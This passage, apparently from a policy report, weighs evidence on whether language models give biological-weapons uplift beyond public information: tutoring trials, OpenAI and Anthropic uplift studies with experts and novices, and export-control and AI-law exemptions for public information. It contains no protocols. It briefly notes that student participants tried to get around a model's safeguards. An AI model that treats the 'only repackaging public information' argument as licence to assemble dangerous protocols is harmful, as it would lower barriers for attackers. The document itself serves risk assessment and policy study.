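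If 0.25 standard deviations is 4.09 points, one standard deviation is about 16.4 points, and the AI tutors' lead over the videos is about 0.38 standard deviations. This is close to the 0.37 from school tutoring, but partly by coincidence, because Northcutt and colleagues calculated the standard deviation from people's gains rather than their scores. The control group also had no lessons on the exam's contents, apart from the few minutes that everyone spent reviewing their mistakes. The trial therefore shows that people learn something from an hour with a language model, and about as much as from an hour with a human, but it can't show how much of that they would have learned from an hour with a GRE textbook.

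Another trial, *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), came closer to isolating the effect of delivery. Students who made mistakes in practice exercises received different kinds of feedback. Some saw only the correct answer, as they might at the back of a textbook. Written explanations did not reliably improve on this, and explanations that a language model tailored to each student's mistake were not detectably better than generic ones. Feedback did help when a language model stepped in after each mistake and used questions to guide the student to the right answer.

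However, students with this questioning tutor spent nearly twice as long practising, so the extra time may explain part of their gain. The result also complicates the critics' argument about personal explanations. If tailoring an explanation adds little, a chatbot may help more by keeping someone working on a mistake until they correct it. People can do this with a book, but they have to notice the mistake themselves.

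People can sometimes learn from written help alone. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a mathematics trial with 274 participants, in which people given ChatGPT's hints had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people given no help. Hints written by human tutors produced gains that were not significantly different from those with ChatGPT. Such hints resemble a textbook's worked examples more than a conversation, so a sceptic can fairly say that part of the benefit credited to tutoring comes from good written material.

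### Learning with help and working with help

The education trial most relevant to the repackaging claim may be one that people usually cite as a warning about AI in schools. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Classes reviewed a mathematics topic with their teacher and then practised on problems. The control group had the course textbook and notes. Two other groups could also use GPT-4. One used an ordinary chat interface called GPT Base, and the other used GPT Tutor, which gave hints and had instructions not to reveal answers. Everyone then took an exam without books or computers.

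| | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Each group mean in the table is the control group's average plus the estimated effect. During practice, GPT Base raised scores by 48% (about 0.5 standard deviations) and GPT Tutor by 127% (about 1.3). On the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group (about 0.2 standard deviations), and those who had used GPT Tutor did no better than the control group.

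This is close to a direct test of a chatbot against a textbook. The model greatly improved pupils' performance while they had it, but not afterwards. Chen, Mackey and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 148 university students learning to write mathematical proofs. Those with access to an AI tutor did better on homework than those without, but not significantly better on exams.

An attacker can keep the chatbot open throughout a project, so the practice scores are the better analogy for most planning and troubleshooting. They count against the substitution premise, because pupils with the textbook had every method they needed and still did much worse. The exam scores matter if a company suspends the attacker's account halfway through a project, because someone who relied on the chatbot may be less able to continue than someone who had studied a book. This would not happen with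 an open model on the attacker's own computer. The exam scores also matter for catching errors, because people who haven't learned the subject are less able to recognise a model's mistakes.

They may also not realise how little they have learned. Pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had done worse on the exam, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they had. The message pupils sent GPT Base most often was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues concluded that they had mainly used it as a "crutch".

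### Tutors that make mistakes

The practice gain from GPT Base depended heavily on its accuracy, and it answered only 51% of the practice questions correctly. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the same paper, estimates that GPT Base would have raised practice scores by 36 percentage points on a problem it always got right, the same gain as GPT Tutor, which had the teachers' solutions. On a problem where GPT Base always reasoned wrongly, the paper estimates that pupils would have scored about 9 points lower than with just the textbook.

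GPT Tutor was also not a pure test of delivery, because the teachers had given it worked answers to the problems pupils were trying to solve, which the textbook presumably did not contain. GPT Base is the fairer comparison with a chatbot trained only on public material.

Models have become far better at school mathematics since 2023. In the *StudentBench* trial, students could dispute the answers to practice questions, and they disputed only about 11% of the mathematics answers from even the most disputed model. Some of those disputes may have been the students' own mistakes. But newer models do not necessarily help students learn more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions, possibly because older versions could already handle most of the coursework.

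That explanation would not apply to specialised laboratory work, where older models made serious mistakes and improvements in accuracy could matter greatly. Teachers can also check a model's answers to school problems in advance, but an unusual experiment may have no known answer to check against. In that case, a person with an incomplete textbook may be better off than one whose tutor confidently gives wrong answers.

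### Manual skill and motivated adults

Most of this research concerns reading and mathematics, which people can learn from words and symbols. The nearest evidence on manual skill comes from surgical training. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four small studies with 268 participants. Experts rated trainees taught by AI systems slightly higher than trainees taught by human experts, by 0.20 points on the rating scale (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), but the reviewers had low certainty in the result. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* covers three trials with 281 medical students. One trial found no significant difference between AI and human tutors, while another found better performance with AI.

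*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, a trial with medical students, tested a system that assessed how they performed an operation in a simulator and gave feedback on that. A chatbot that reads typed descriptions can't watch someone's hands, so these results may not show that it could teach manual skill as well as a person can. This may be one reason why the novices in the Boston laboratory trial gained so little from one. Cameras could narrow this difference, but the software would still need to recognize good technique for the task.

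Differences in age and motivation also limit the comparison. In the meta-analysis by Kraft and colleagues, 73% of the effect estimates came from programmes that teach young children to read. Human tutors also have to get children to turn up, pay attention and keep going. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Five Years of Tutoring Research* notes that students seem to use AI tutors more effectively when a person is alongside them, and that low engagement probably limits the benefit. An adult who badly wants to finish a project needs less of this help and might use a chatbot for far more hours than a bored pupil.

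But the same adult would also work harder with a textbook. If school tutoring helps largely by making reluctant children study, the gap between a tutor and a book should be smaller for someone who studies without being told to. If it helps mostly through feedback, the gap may be just as large for adults, and may be larger in subjects where they can't tell on their own whether they got it right, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment couldn't.

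## Whether novices or experts gain more

Most of the trials described so far tested people with little or no laboratory training. Researchers disagree about whether language models help these people most. Some predict that novices gain more, because a model supplies the vocabulary, background and judgement that experts already have. Others predict that experts gain more, because they ask better questions, notice wrong answers and can use a brief hint.

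The results from novices don't show whether novices or experts gain more from models. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models outscored experts on three of four task sets, but none of the experts had a model, so the trial didn't measure how much one would have helped them.

### The largest gain and the highest level

"Who gains more" can mean whose results improve most or who ends up most capable, and the answers can differ. In an invented example, novices average 10 out of 100 on a planning task with the internet alone and 40 with a model, while experts average 60 and 75. Novices gain twice as many points as experts, but experts with a model still score much higher than novices with one.

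Which group matters more for safety depends on how good a plan has to be before it works. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the shares who reach two possible standards are:

| Score needed | Novices, internet only | Novices with a model | Experts, internet only | Experts with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 50% | 97.7% | 99.98% |
| 70 | Almost none | 0.1% | 16% | 69% |

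Suppose there are 100,000 novices and 1,000 experts. If the task requires a score of 40, the model makes about 49,900 more novices capable of it but only 23 more experts, because nearly all the experts could already do it. If the task requires a score of 70, the model makes about 135 more novices and 533 more experts capable, although there are a hundred times as many novices.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the Boston laboratory trial on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that gains among experts matter more for catastrophic risk and will come first. That is plausible for a very difficult project, since experts start closer to success, but the argument also requires that some experts want to cause harm.

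### OpenAI's experts and students

The trial that OpenAI published in January 2024 included fifty experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty novices, who were students with at least one university course in the subject. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. All participants wrote answers to five tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists who didn't know which participants had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

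With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy was 0.88 points higher and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer included, was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. Taken at face value, these figures support the prediction that experts gain more.

The experts, however, used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts', and some students spent a good deal of time trying to get around the safeguards. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups. The experts' larger gain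 could have come from their expertise, their unrestricted model or chance.

OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but critics disputed its method. It had tested each task, group and measure separately and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, the threshold would be 0.5%. Researchers use the correction because running many tests makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy, which needs no correction, would have been significant.

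The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI should have relied on that single test, because the study's one obvious question was whether a model makes people more accurate. He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing heads, which happens by chance once in 32 attempts. The comparison overstates the evidence because the same people did all five tasks. If the stronger experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task.

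Marcus highlighted one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 17% of the time. Marcus also picked out the most striking of several tasks, which is what the correction is meant to guard against.

He was right about the main question, though, and Walsh noted that the verdict depended on the correction. OpenAI itself wrote that standard methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger could do far more harm. The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 made people's written answers somewhat more accurate, but poor evidence about which group benefited more. GPT-4 is also now far behind the leading models.

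### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Most later evidence on experts comes from Anthropic, the only company with a human uplift trial listed in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison. Anthropic describes its trials in system cards, which it publishes to report on the abilities and safety of each new model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which people with doctoral-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme, which included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make a protocol unworkable. The second-to-last column in the table below shows the internet-only group's implied score, which is each score divided by the reported ratio.

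| Model | Average score with the model | Ratio to internet only | Implied internet-only score | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 5.8 |

The ratio rose only slightly between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but the gap in points grew by almost half, from about 0.22 to 0.33. Participants in the later trial had four days instead of two, which also helped the internet-only group and kept the ratio down. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the ratio threshold.

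In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by giving biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, 16 hours to write a similar protocol. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten with Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than those of the six people with only the internet. The average scores appear to be 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, but these figures are one reading of a chart. Anthropic doesn't state them in its written account, and the lower one is uncertain.

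An average of 4.3 critical failures would have counted as an important signal under the threshold set for Opus 4.5, but Anthropic had since lowered the threshold to 1.8, on the grounds that the task concerned a virus with an already published protocol. Under either threshold, none of the biologists wrote a complete protocol, and even the best protocol contained two critical failures.

Anthropic also had the model attempt the task five times on its own, with additional software tools. These attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, about as many as the biologists who used the model. If trained people got more out of a model by asking better questions and catching its mistakes, they should have done better than the model alone. Five attempts could easily have missed a moderate advantage, but the result suggests that most of the gain came from the information the model provided.

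These biologists were experts in biology but novices at this kind of virology, which most people with a doctorate in biology have never done. Similarly, several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview for dangerous abilities independently remarked that the model helped most in the fields they knew least. One cautioned that this might be partly an illusion, since people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

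The same tests show the difference between how much a model helps people and how well they perform with it. In a separate exercise, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders judged that no plan was both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. Specialists in virology and weapons defence who worked with the model consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. But Anthropic assumes that such specialists can find credible routes to catastrophe without a model, so their results are only weak evidence of how much it helped them.

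### Specialists against generalists

In two exercises later in 2026, every team had a language model and planned how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, which kept differences in prompting skill from deciding the result. Some of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, and the others were microbiologists without that background.

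With Claude Mythos 5, released in June, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic concluded that access to the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. The result could also be luck, since generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time if all six teams were equally good.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September system card, with only two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists did slightly better. According to Anthropic, the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was that they noticed technical details, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that the model had not mentioned.

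The two exercises suggest that a good model narrows the gap between the written plans of specialists and those of other trained biologists. Neither exercise had a group without a model, so the size of the original gap is unknown. The exercises also don't show that a model would bring a novice, such as a theatre student, up to the same level, because even the generalists had doctorates.

Other tests in the same system cards suggest that experts gain more. In chemistry, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more capable help to people with more scientific expertise, although non-experts using the model also did significantly better than a group with only the internet. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Some of Anthropic's science fellows, testing a model for the first time, found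 they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that produced useful answers.

### A threat that was not yet public

Language models have many published protocols to repackage. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Kevin Esvelt tested a case in which the important conclusion was not online. In late 2024, he knew that a 299-page report on mirror bacteria was about to appear. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. The report's 43 authors had concluded, after initial doubts, that these organisms could be catastrophic.

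Just before publication, Esvelt (2025) gave twelve people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. The ten who could use both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search averaged 28.5 out of 100. The two with web search alone averaged 43.5, and an old magazine article on the subject scored 36. With only two people in the control group, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the results give no sign that the model helped, and its incorrect arguments that the bacteria could not grow often misled users.

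Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to reveal what he knew. After 15 minutes, the model's summary scored 80.2. The trained participants had mostly accepted the model's first claims, while he had asked for examples and made it reconsider. A smaller model scored 5 even with his questions.

This is the clearest case of a knowledgeable user getting more from a model than other trained people could, but Esvelt already knew the conclusion and may have unintentionally steered the model towards it. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the grading. The researchers with the private checklist in the 2023 Llama 2 exercise had a similar advantage. An expert who doesn't already know the answer may be much closer to a novice than to Esvelt.

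Esvelt's test is relevant to the grades of answer described earlier because the right prediction was an inference that nobody had yet published. The model had the relevant facts and could draw the inference, but only when someone who already knew the answer kept asking. Esvelt expected that later models might do the same for experts who did not know of the threat, and eventually for untrained people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and one example can't show how far newer models have progressed toward this.

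### Evidence from ordinary work

Economists have larger studies of who gains from language models, though in very different jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,179 customer support agents at a company that gradually introduced a language model assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents with access resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled agents gained very little. In the version published in 2025, the best agents showed a small decline in quality.

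According to the economists, the assistant had learned from past conversations what the best agents did, and passed this on to the others. That resembles Sandbrink's view that models could supply knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. But support agents handle similar problems many times a day, and their employer had records of thousands of good answers. A model has far fewer good examples of a rare laboratory procedure to learn from, and someone attempting one may wait days to find out whether the advice worked. The study therefore supports the prediction that novices gain more on common, well-documented tasks, but gives less reason to expect the same pattern in unusual ones.

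In a 2025 trial, METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use the tools. Beforehand they had expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%.

The 2026 follow-up, with newer tools, suggested a speedup instead. METR's early estimates were that programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the new figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

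The reversal is a reason not to treat any ranking of novices and experts as permanent. Familiarity with the work may also matter more than expertise. METR's programmers knew their own projects better than any model did, just as a virologist would know more than a model about a virus they had studied for years. Most experts who tried to make a weapon would have to do unfamiliar work, as the biologists in Anthropic's trials did.

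The programmers' mistaken beliefs are more directly relevant to biology, because much of the evidence on experts is their own opinion. Seven of nine participants in the second rice exercise said the task would have been impossible without Mythos 5.1. People who have just finished a project with a model might easily misjudge how they would have managed without it, so the scored trials with control groups deserve more weight.

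### When the user can already find the papers

The argument that language models only replace an internet search should be strongest for experts, who know the vocabulary, can judge a paper and have often read the literature already. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips were "already just a quick internet search away", and that GPT-4 did not save participants in its study any time. If a model offered only access to information, biologists with doctorates should have gained little from it.

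The internet-only groups in Anthropic's trials had such training, the same public sources as the people with models, and days to use them, but still earned only about a third of the marks. Access to documents that the others couldn't reach therefore doesn't fully explain why the people with models scored higher. Help with choosing between sources, combining them into one protocol and filling in unwritten steps is a more likely explanation, but the trials didn't measure these separately.

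A sceptic has two good replies. First, finding the right papers in an unfamiliar speciality is still a problem of access, even for someone with a doctorate, and specialists might have closed the gap given enough weeks. Second, the scoring may overstate how well models do. OpenAI warned that models write long answers full of relevant detail, whereas people often leave out things they have found and consider important. Anthropic's 96-point marking scheme could also reward long, detailed answers. Counting critical failures reduces the problem, but a longer protocol is also less likely to omit something essential.

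Anthropic tested something close to the repackaging claim by asking experts to rate each model's help from 0 to 4, where 0 meant no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts compared its help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No one gave any model a 4, which meant rare insights from a world-leading expert. Most of these experts therefore rejected the strong form of the claim, but they did not believe that the model had told them anything new to science.

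A gain among experts also weakens the blocker premise in a way that a gain among novices does not, because the premise relies heavily on the years of practice that novices lack and an experienced virologist already has. The main protection against such a person is that hardly any virologists want to do harm, and a model doesn't change that.

Nobody knows how much a model helps experts in the lab. The Boston trial and the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues both recruited novices, and no published wet lab trial appears to have compared experts with and without a language model. Experts are expensive and differ widely in skill, so small groups would be hard to compare. Researchers could instead have each expert do similar procedures with and without a model. Most experts would succeed eventually, so researchers could record the time taken and the number of failed attempts.

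AI companies don't always run even the written trials. For Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic relied on automated tests because it judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. It also wrote that getting the most scientific help from models is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of using them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* has since urged the company to run more evaluations with people and to have outsiders assess the risk. Novices' large gains in written trials mostly disappeared in the laboratory. Experts might keep more of theirs, because they already know how to handle the materials and recognise a failed step, but no trial has tested this yet.

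## Exemptions for publicly available information in law

In Anthropic's trials, biologists who could search the whole internet still wrote much better protocols when they also had a model. Many laws nevertheless exempt information that the public can already get. A company whose chatbot gives a dangerous answer may therefore be able to argue in its defence that the chatbot only repackaged public information. Whether this defence works depends on how each law defines "public", and few of the definitions were written with answers assembled from public information in mind.

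### Why laws leave public information alone

These exemptions exist partly to protect free speech. In the United States, the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop people from repeating what others have printed, and courts are especially suspicious of orders that block publication in advance. Governments also want to protect research, because scientists can't check or extend work that nobody is allowed to describe to them. In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that agencies should classify the work if national security required control.

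The remaining reason is that restricting published information is futile. If a paper is in every university library, requiring a licence to send it abroad burdens honest exporters and hardly slows down anyone else.

Among the arguments for these exemptions, only the argument from futility depends on the substitution premise. A government could believe that a published paper would greatly help an attacker and still exempt it to protect speech or science. An exemption for public information therefore does not mean the government has found that the information is harmless, or that a chatbot that repeats it adds nothing.

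The reasons for these exemptions also suggest different tests. An exemption meant to protect speech can depend on whether somebody has published the material, and one meant to protect research can depend on whether the researchers intend to publish it. An exemption based on the futility of restricting available information should depend on whether the person who wants the information could really get it, which is much harder to establish. Export rules mostly use the first two tests.

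### American export rules

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Sending controlled technical information to someone abroad counts as an export. Section 734.7, titled *Published* in the eCFR, exempts unclassified technology once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Technology qualifies if it is available this way through subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences or public websites.

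Under the section, information can count as public even if an ordinary reader could not find or understand it. A thesis that nobody has opened since 1974 counts, just as a Wikipedia article does, if the library holding it is open to everyone. Authors can also send an unpublished manuscript to journal editors and reviewers, including foreign ones, if they intend the contents to become public on acceptance.

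In Section 734.8, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extends the exemption to fundamental research. The exemption covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a journal accepts it.

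Researchers can also lose this exemption. If a company decides to keep its results proprietary, the export rules apply to them again, although a short delay to protect a patent does not end the exemption. Kimberly Orr, a biologist at the bureau, advised life scientists to consider before starting whether a project might move from open research into unpublished work (Orr, in *How not to "run afowl" of deemed export regulations*).

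Section 734.7 has two exceptions. One concerns encryption software, and the other covers files for making firearms that someone has posted online in a form "ready for insertion into a computer numerically controlled machine tool" or a 3D printer. Such a file stays controlled even though anyone can download it, while a printed description of the same firearm part in a library book would be exempt.

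American export law already treats form as important for at least one kind of public information. The file saves its user most of the work between reading about a part and having one. A chatbot's answer about biology saves much less, because the reader still has to do the laboratory work. But the exception shows that regulators can control a usable version of something without controlling the knowledge behind it.

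The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a separate set of rules, govern weapons and military technology. Their definition of controlled technical data excludes public-domain information and general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* quotes the definition of public domain as information that is published and "generally accessible or available to the public". The definition lists ways for information to become public, starting with newsstands and bookstores. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* summarises the rest of the list as including patents, open conferences in the United States, open websites and other releases that the government has authorised.

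The arms rules limit the research exemption to accredited American institutions of higher learning, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, whereas the exemption in the commerce rules can also cover research elsewhere. Even where either exemption applies, sending public information to a country under embargo may require a licence, according to Stony Brook University.

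### A licence to submit a paper

The best-known test of these exemptions in biology took place in the Netherlands. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced findings about H5N1 bird flu at a conference in Malta. He prepared a paper for the American journal *Science*. A US government advisory board at first wanted some details of the methods left out. In March 2012 it recommended publishing a revised version, although a third of its members still objected.

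The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence, because the virus was on the control list in the European Union's Regulation 428/2009 and the manuscript was going outside the EU. According to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017), nobody in Europe had needed a licence before to submit a paper to an international journal. Exporting without one carried a penalty of up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

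The regulation exempted information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier claimed both exemptions. He first intended to publish without a licence (CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*), but the ministry rejected his reading of the law and he applied under protest. On 27 April 2012 the responsible minister told parliament that he had decided to grant the licence (Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012)), and *Science* published the paper in June. The Erasmus Medical Center then went to court, arguing that Fouchier should not have been required to apply for a licence.

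On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland rejected both exemptions. It reasoned that judges should read them narrowly because the regulation's purpose was to stop the spread of weapons. Fouchier's lawyer had argued that the methods were already well known. The court said the study went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish it as a further sign that it was new.

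Under the regulation, basic research had to be "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The judges decided that Fouchier's team had pursued "a practical goal", and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). Fouchier had weakened his case by describing the study both as basic science and as useful for disease surveillance and for developing vaccines and drugs.

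Under the public-domain ruling, almost any paper worth submitting to a journal would fail the court's test on the day its author submits it, because journals want new findings. Once the journal publishes the paper, the same text is in the public domain. The licence therefore controls only the first release, and a government that grants one can't take the information back.

On 18 June 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the lower court's decision, holding that Fouchier had suffered no damage and that the lower court should not have heard his claim (Kanetake, *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*). He had asked for a licence and received one. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. The Dutch government told parliament that the ruling left its system of export control in place (Tweede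 Kamer).

Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in research ethics, described the practical result in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He wrote that most people concerned thought scientists still had to ask for a licence, and that anyone who objected should sue before asking. He could not say what would happen to a researcher who published without one. In principle, a paper in a Dutch journal should not need a licence, but a digital article can spread worldwide within minutes.

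The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 and kept both exemptions. The current American rules, by contrast, exempt sending a manuscript to a foreign editor even before it is published. The same manuscript could therefore need a licence to go from Rotterdam to a journal in Washington but not from Wisconsin to a journal in London.

Fouchier and two colleagues also made the repackaging claim about their own paper. They argued that people with bad intentions did not need its details, because methods for creating similar viruses were already widely published. Enemark, a specialist in health and security, answered that publishing not only releases data but also assembles scattered information that readers might otherwise need much time and skill to gather. He granted that a reader could still follow a method wrongly or miss something essential. The exchange took place years before chatbots became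 a concern, but Enemark's reply applies to them with little change.

The 2013 judgment gives his argument only limited support. Fouchier's team had new experimental results, so the judges did not have to decide whether a mere collection of known methods would have been in the public domain.

### Laws on AI models

California legislators have twice written the repackaging claim into AI bills. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", including mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill as introduced that February covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", which is close to a legal definition of uplift.

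The final text replaced that comparison with an exclusion for harm that came from information "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the models the bill covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for other reasons, mainly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It defines "catastrophic risk" partly as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological or similar weapon. The definition excludes risk from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots).

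The exclusions in SB 1047 and SB 53 sound alike but set different tests. SB 1047's would have depended on whether an ordinary person could reasonably access the information. A paper that only specialists could find might fail that test even if it counted as public under the export regulations. SB 53 doesn't mention an ordinary person, but it does require that the information be public in a similar form, so the state could argue that a clear set of instructions differs from the scattered pages it came from. A developer could reply that "form" requires only that the same content exist somewhere in writing. No court appears to have interpreted the phrase.

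Neither exclusion lets a developer point to a rival's chatbot as the other source. This partly addresses the moving baseline problem, in which each new model adds only a little to the one before. It leaves open how to treat the growing number of web pages written by chatbots. If somebody posts a model's answer on a website, lawyers could argue over whether the source is the site or the model.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It doesn't forbid models from giving any particular answer. The exclusion for publicly available information lets developers leave some risks out of their frameworks and incident reports. It may cover less than it seems to, because it applies to "information" while the risk is defined by "assistance". When someone troubleshoots a failed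 experiment with a chatbot, the advice depends on what they report, and the same conversation won't be published elsewhere.

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had no separate exclusion for public information and relied on causation instead. Harm done by another person counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Under such a rule, a developer could still argue that the attacker would have found the information anyway, but this would be an argument about the facts of one case rather than a general exemption.

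New York has since amended the act to follow California's framework much more closely. The amended act probably copied the exclusion along with California's definitions, and if so, it has the same ambiguities. The effect of Illinois' SB 315 also depends on whether its definition of the risk copies the exclusion.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that helps companies comply with the AI Act, has no comparable exclusion. Signatories must assess the risk that their models help people carry out biological attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". A summary of public material could lower those barriers, so a signatory can't dismiss the risk just by showing that the information its model gives is already online. It would still need to show what difference the model makes, and evidence that people do equally well with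 a search engine would count in its favour.

### Rules that reach public facts

American classification law contains the clearest official statement that a collection of public items can be secret. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship". That connection must meet the usual standards for classification and must not already be evident from the separate items.

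Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease is a harmless example of such an association. The order does not apply to most private authors, however, because officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. They could therefore classify a national laboratory's compilation but not an identical one made by a hobbyist.

Nuclear law is stricter. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data about nuclear weapon design regardless of its source, so a private person can create secret information without seeing a secret document. In 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article's author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public literature, interviews and visits to weapons plants.

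In *United States v. Progressive*, the government argued that it could restrict public information if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He concluded that the magazine's article contained vital concepts he could not find in the public realm, so he did not have to rely solely on the government's argument about compiling public information.

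Even if some of the information was public, the judge wrote, Morland had needed expertise to tell relevant material from irrelevant, and "the right questions had to be asked". The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he feared it could help a medium-sized country work faster by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Critics of the repackaging claim now say that chatbots offer much the same help.

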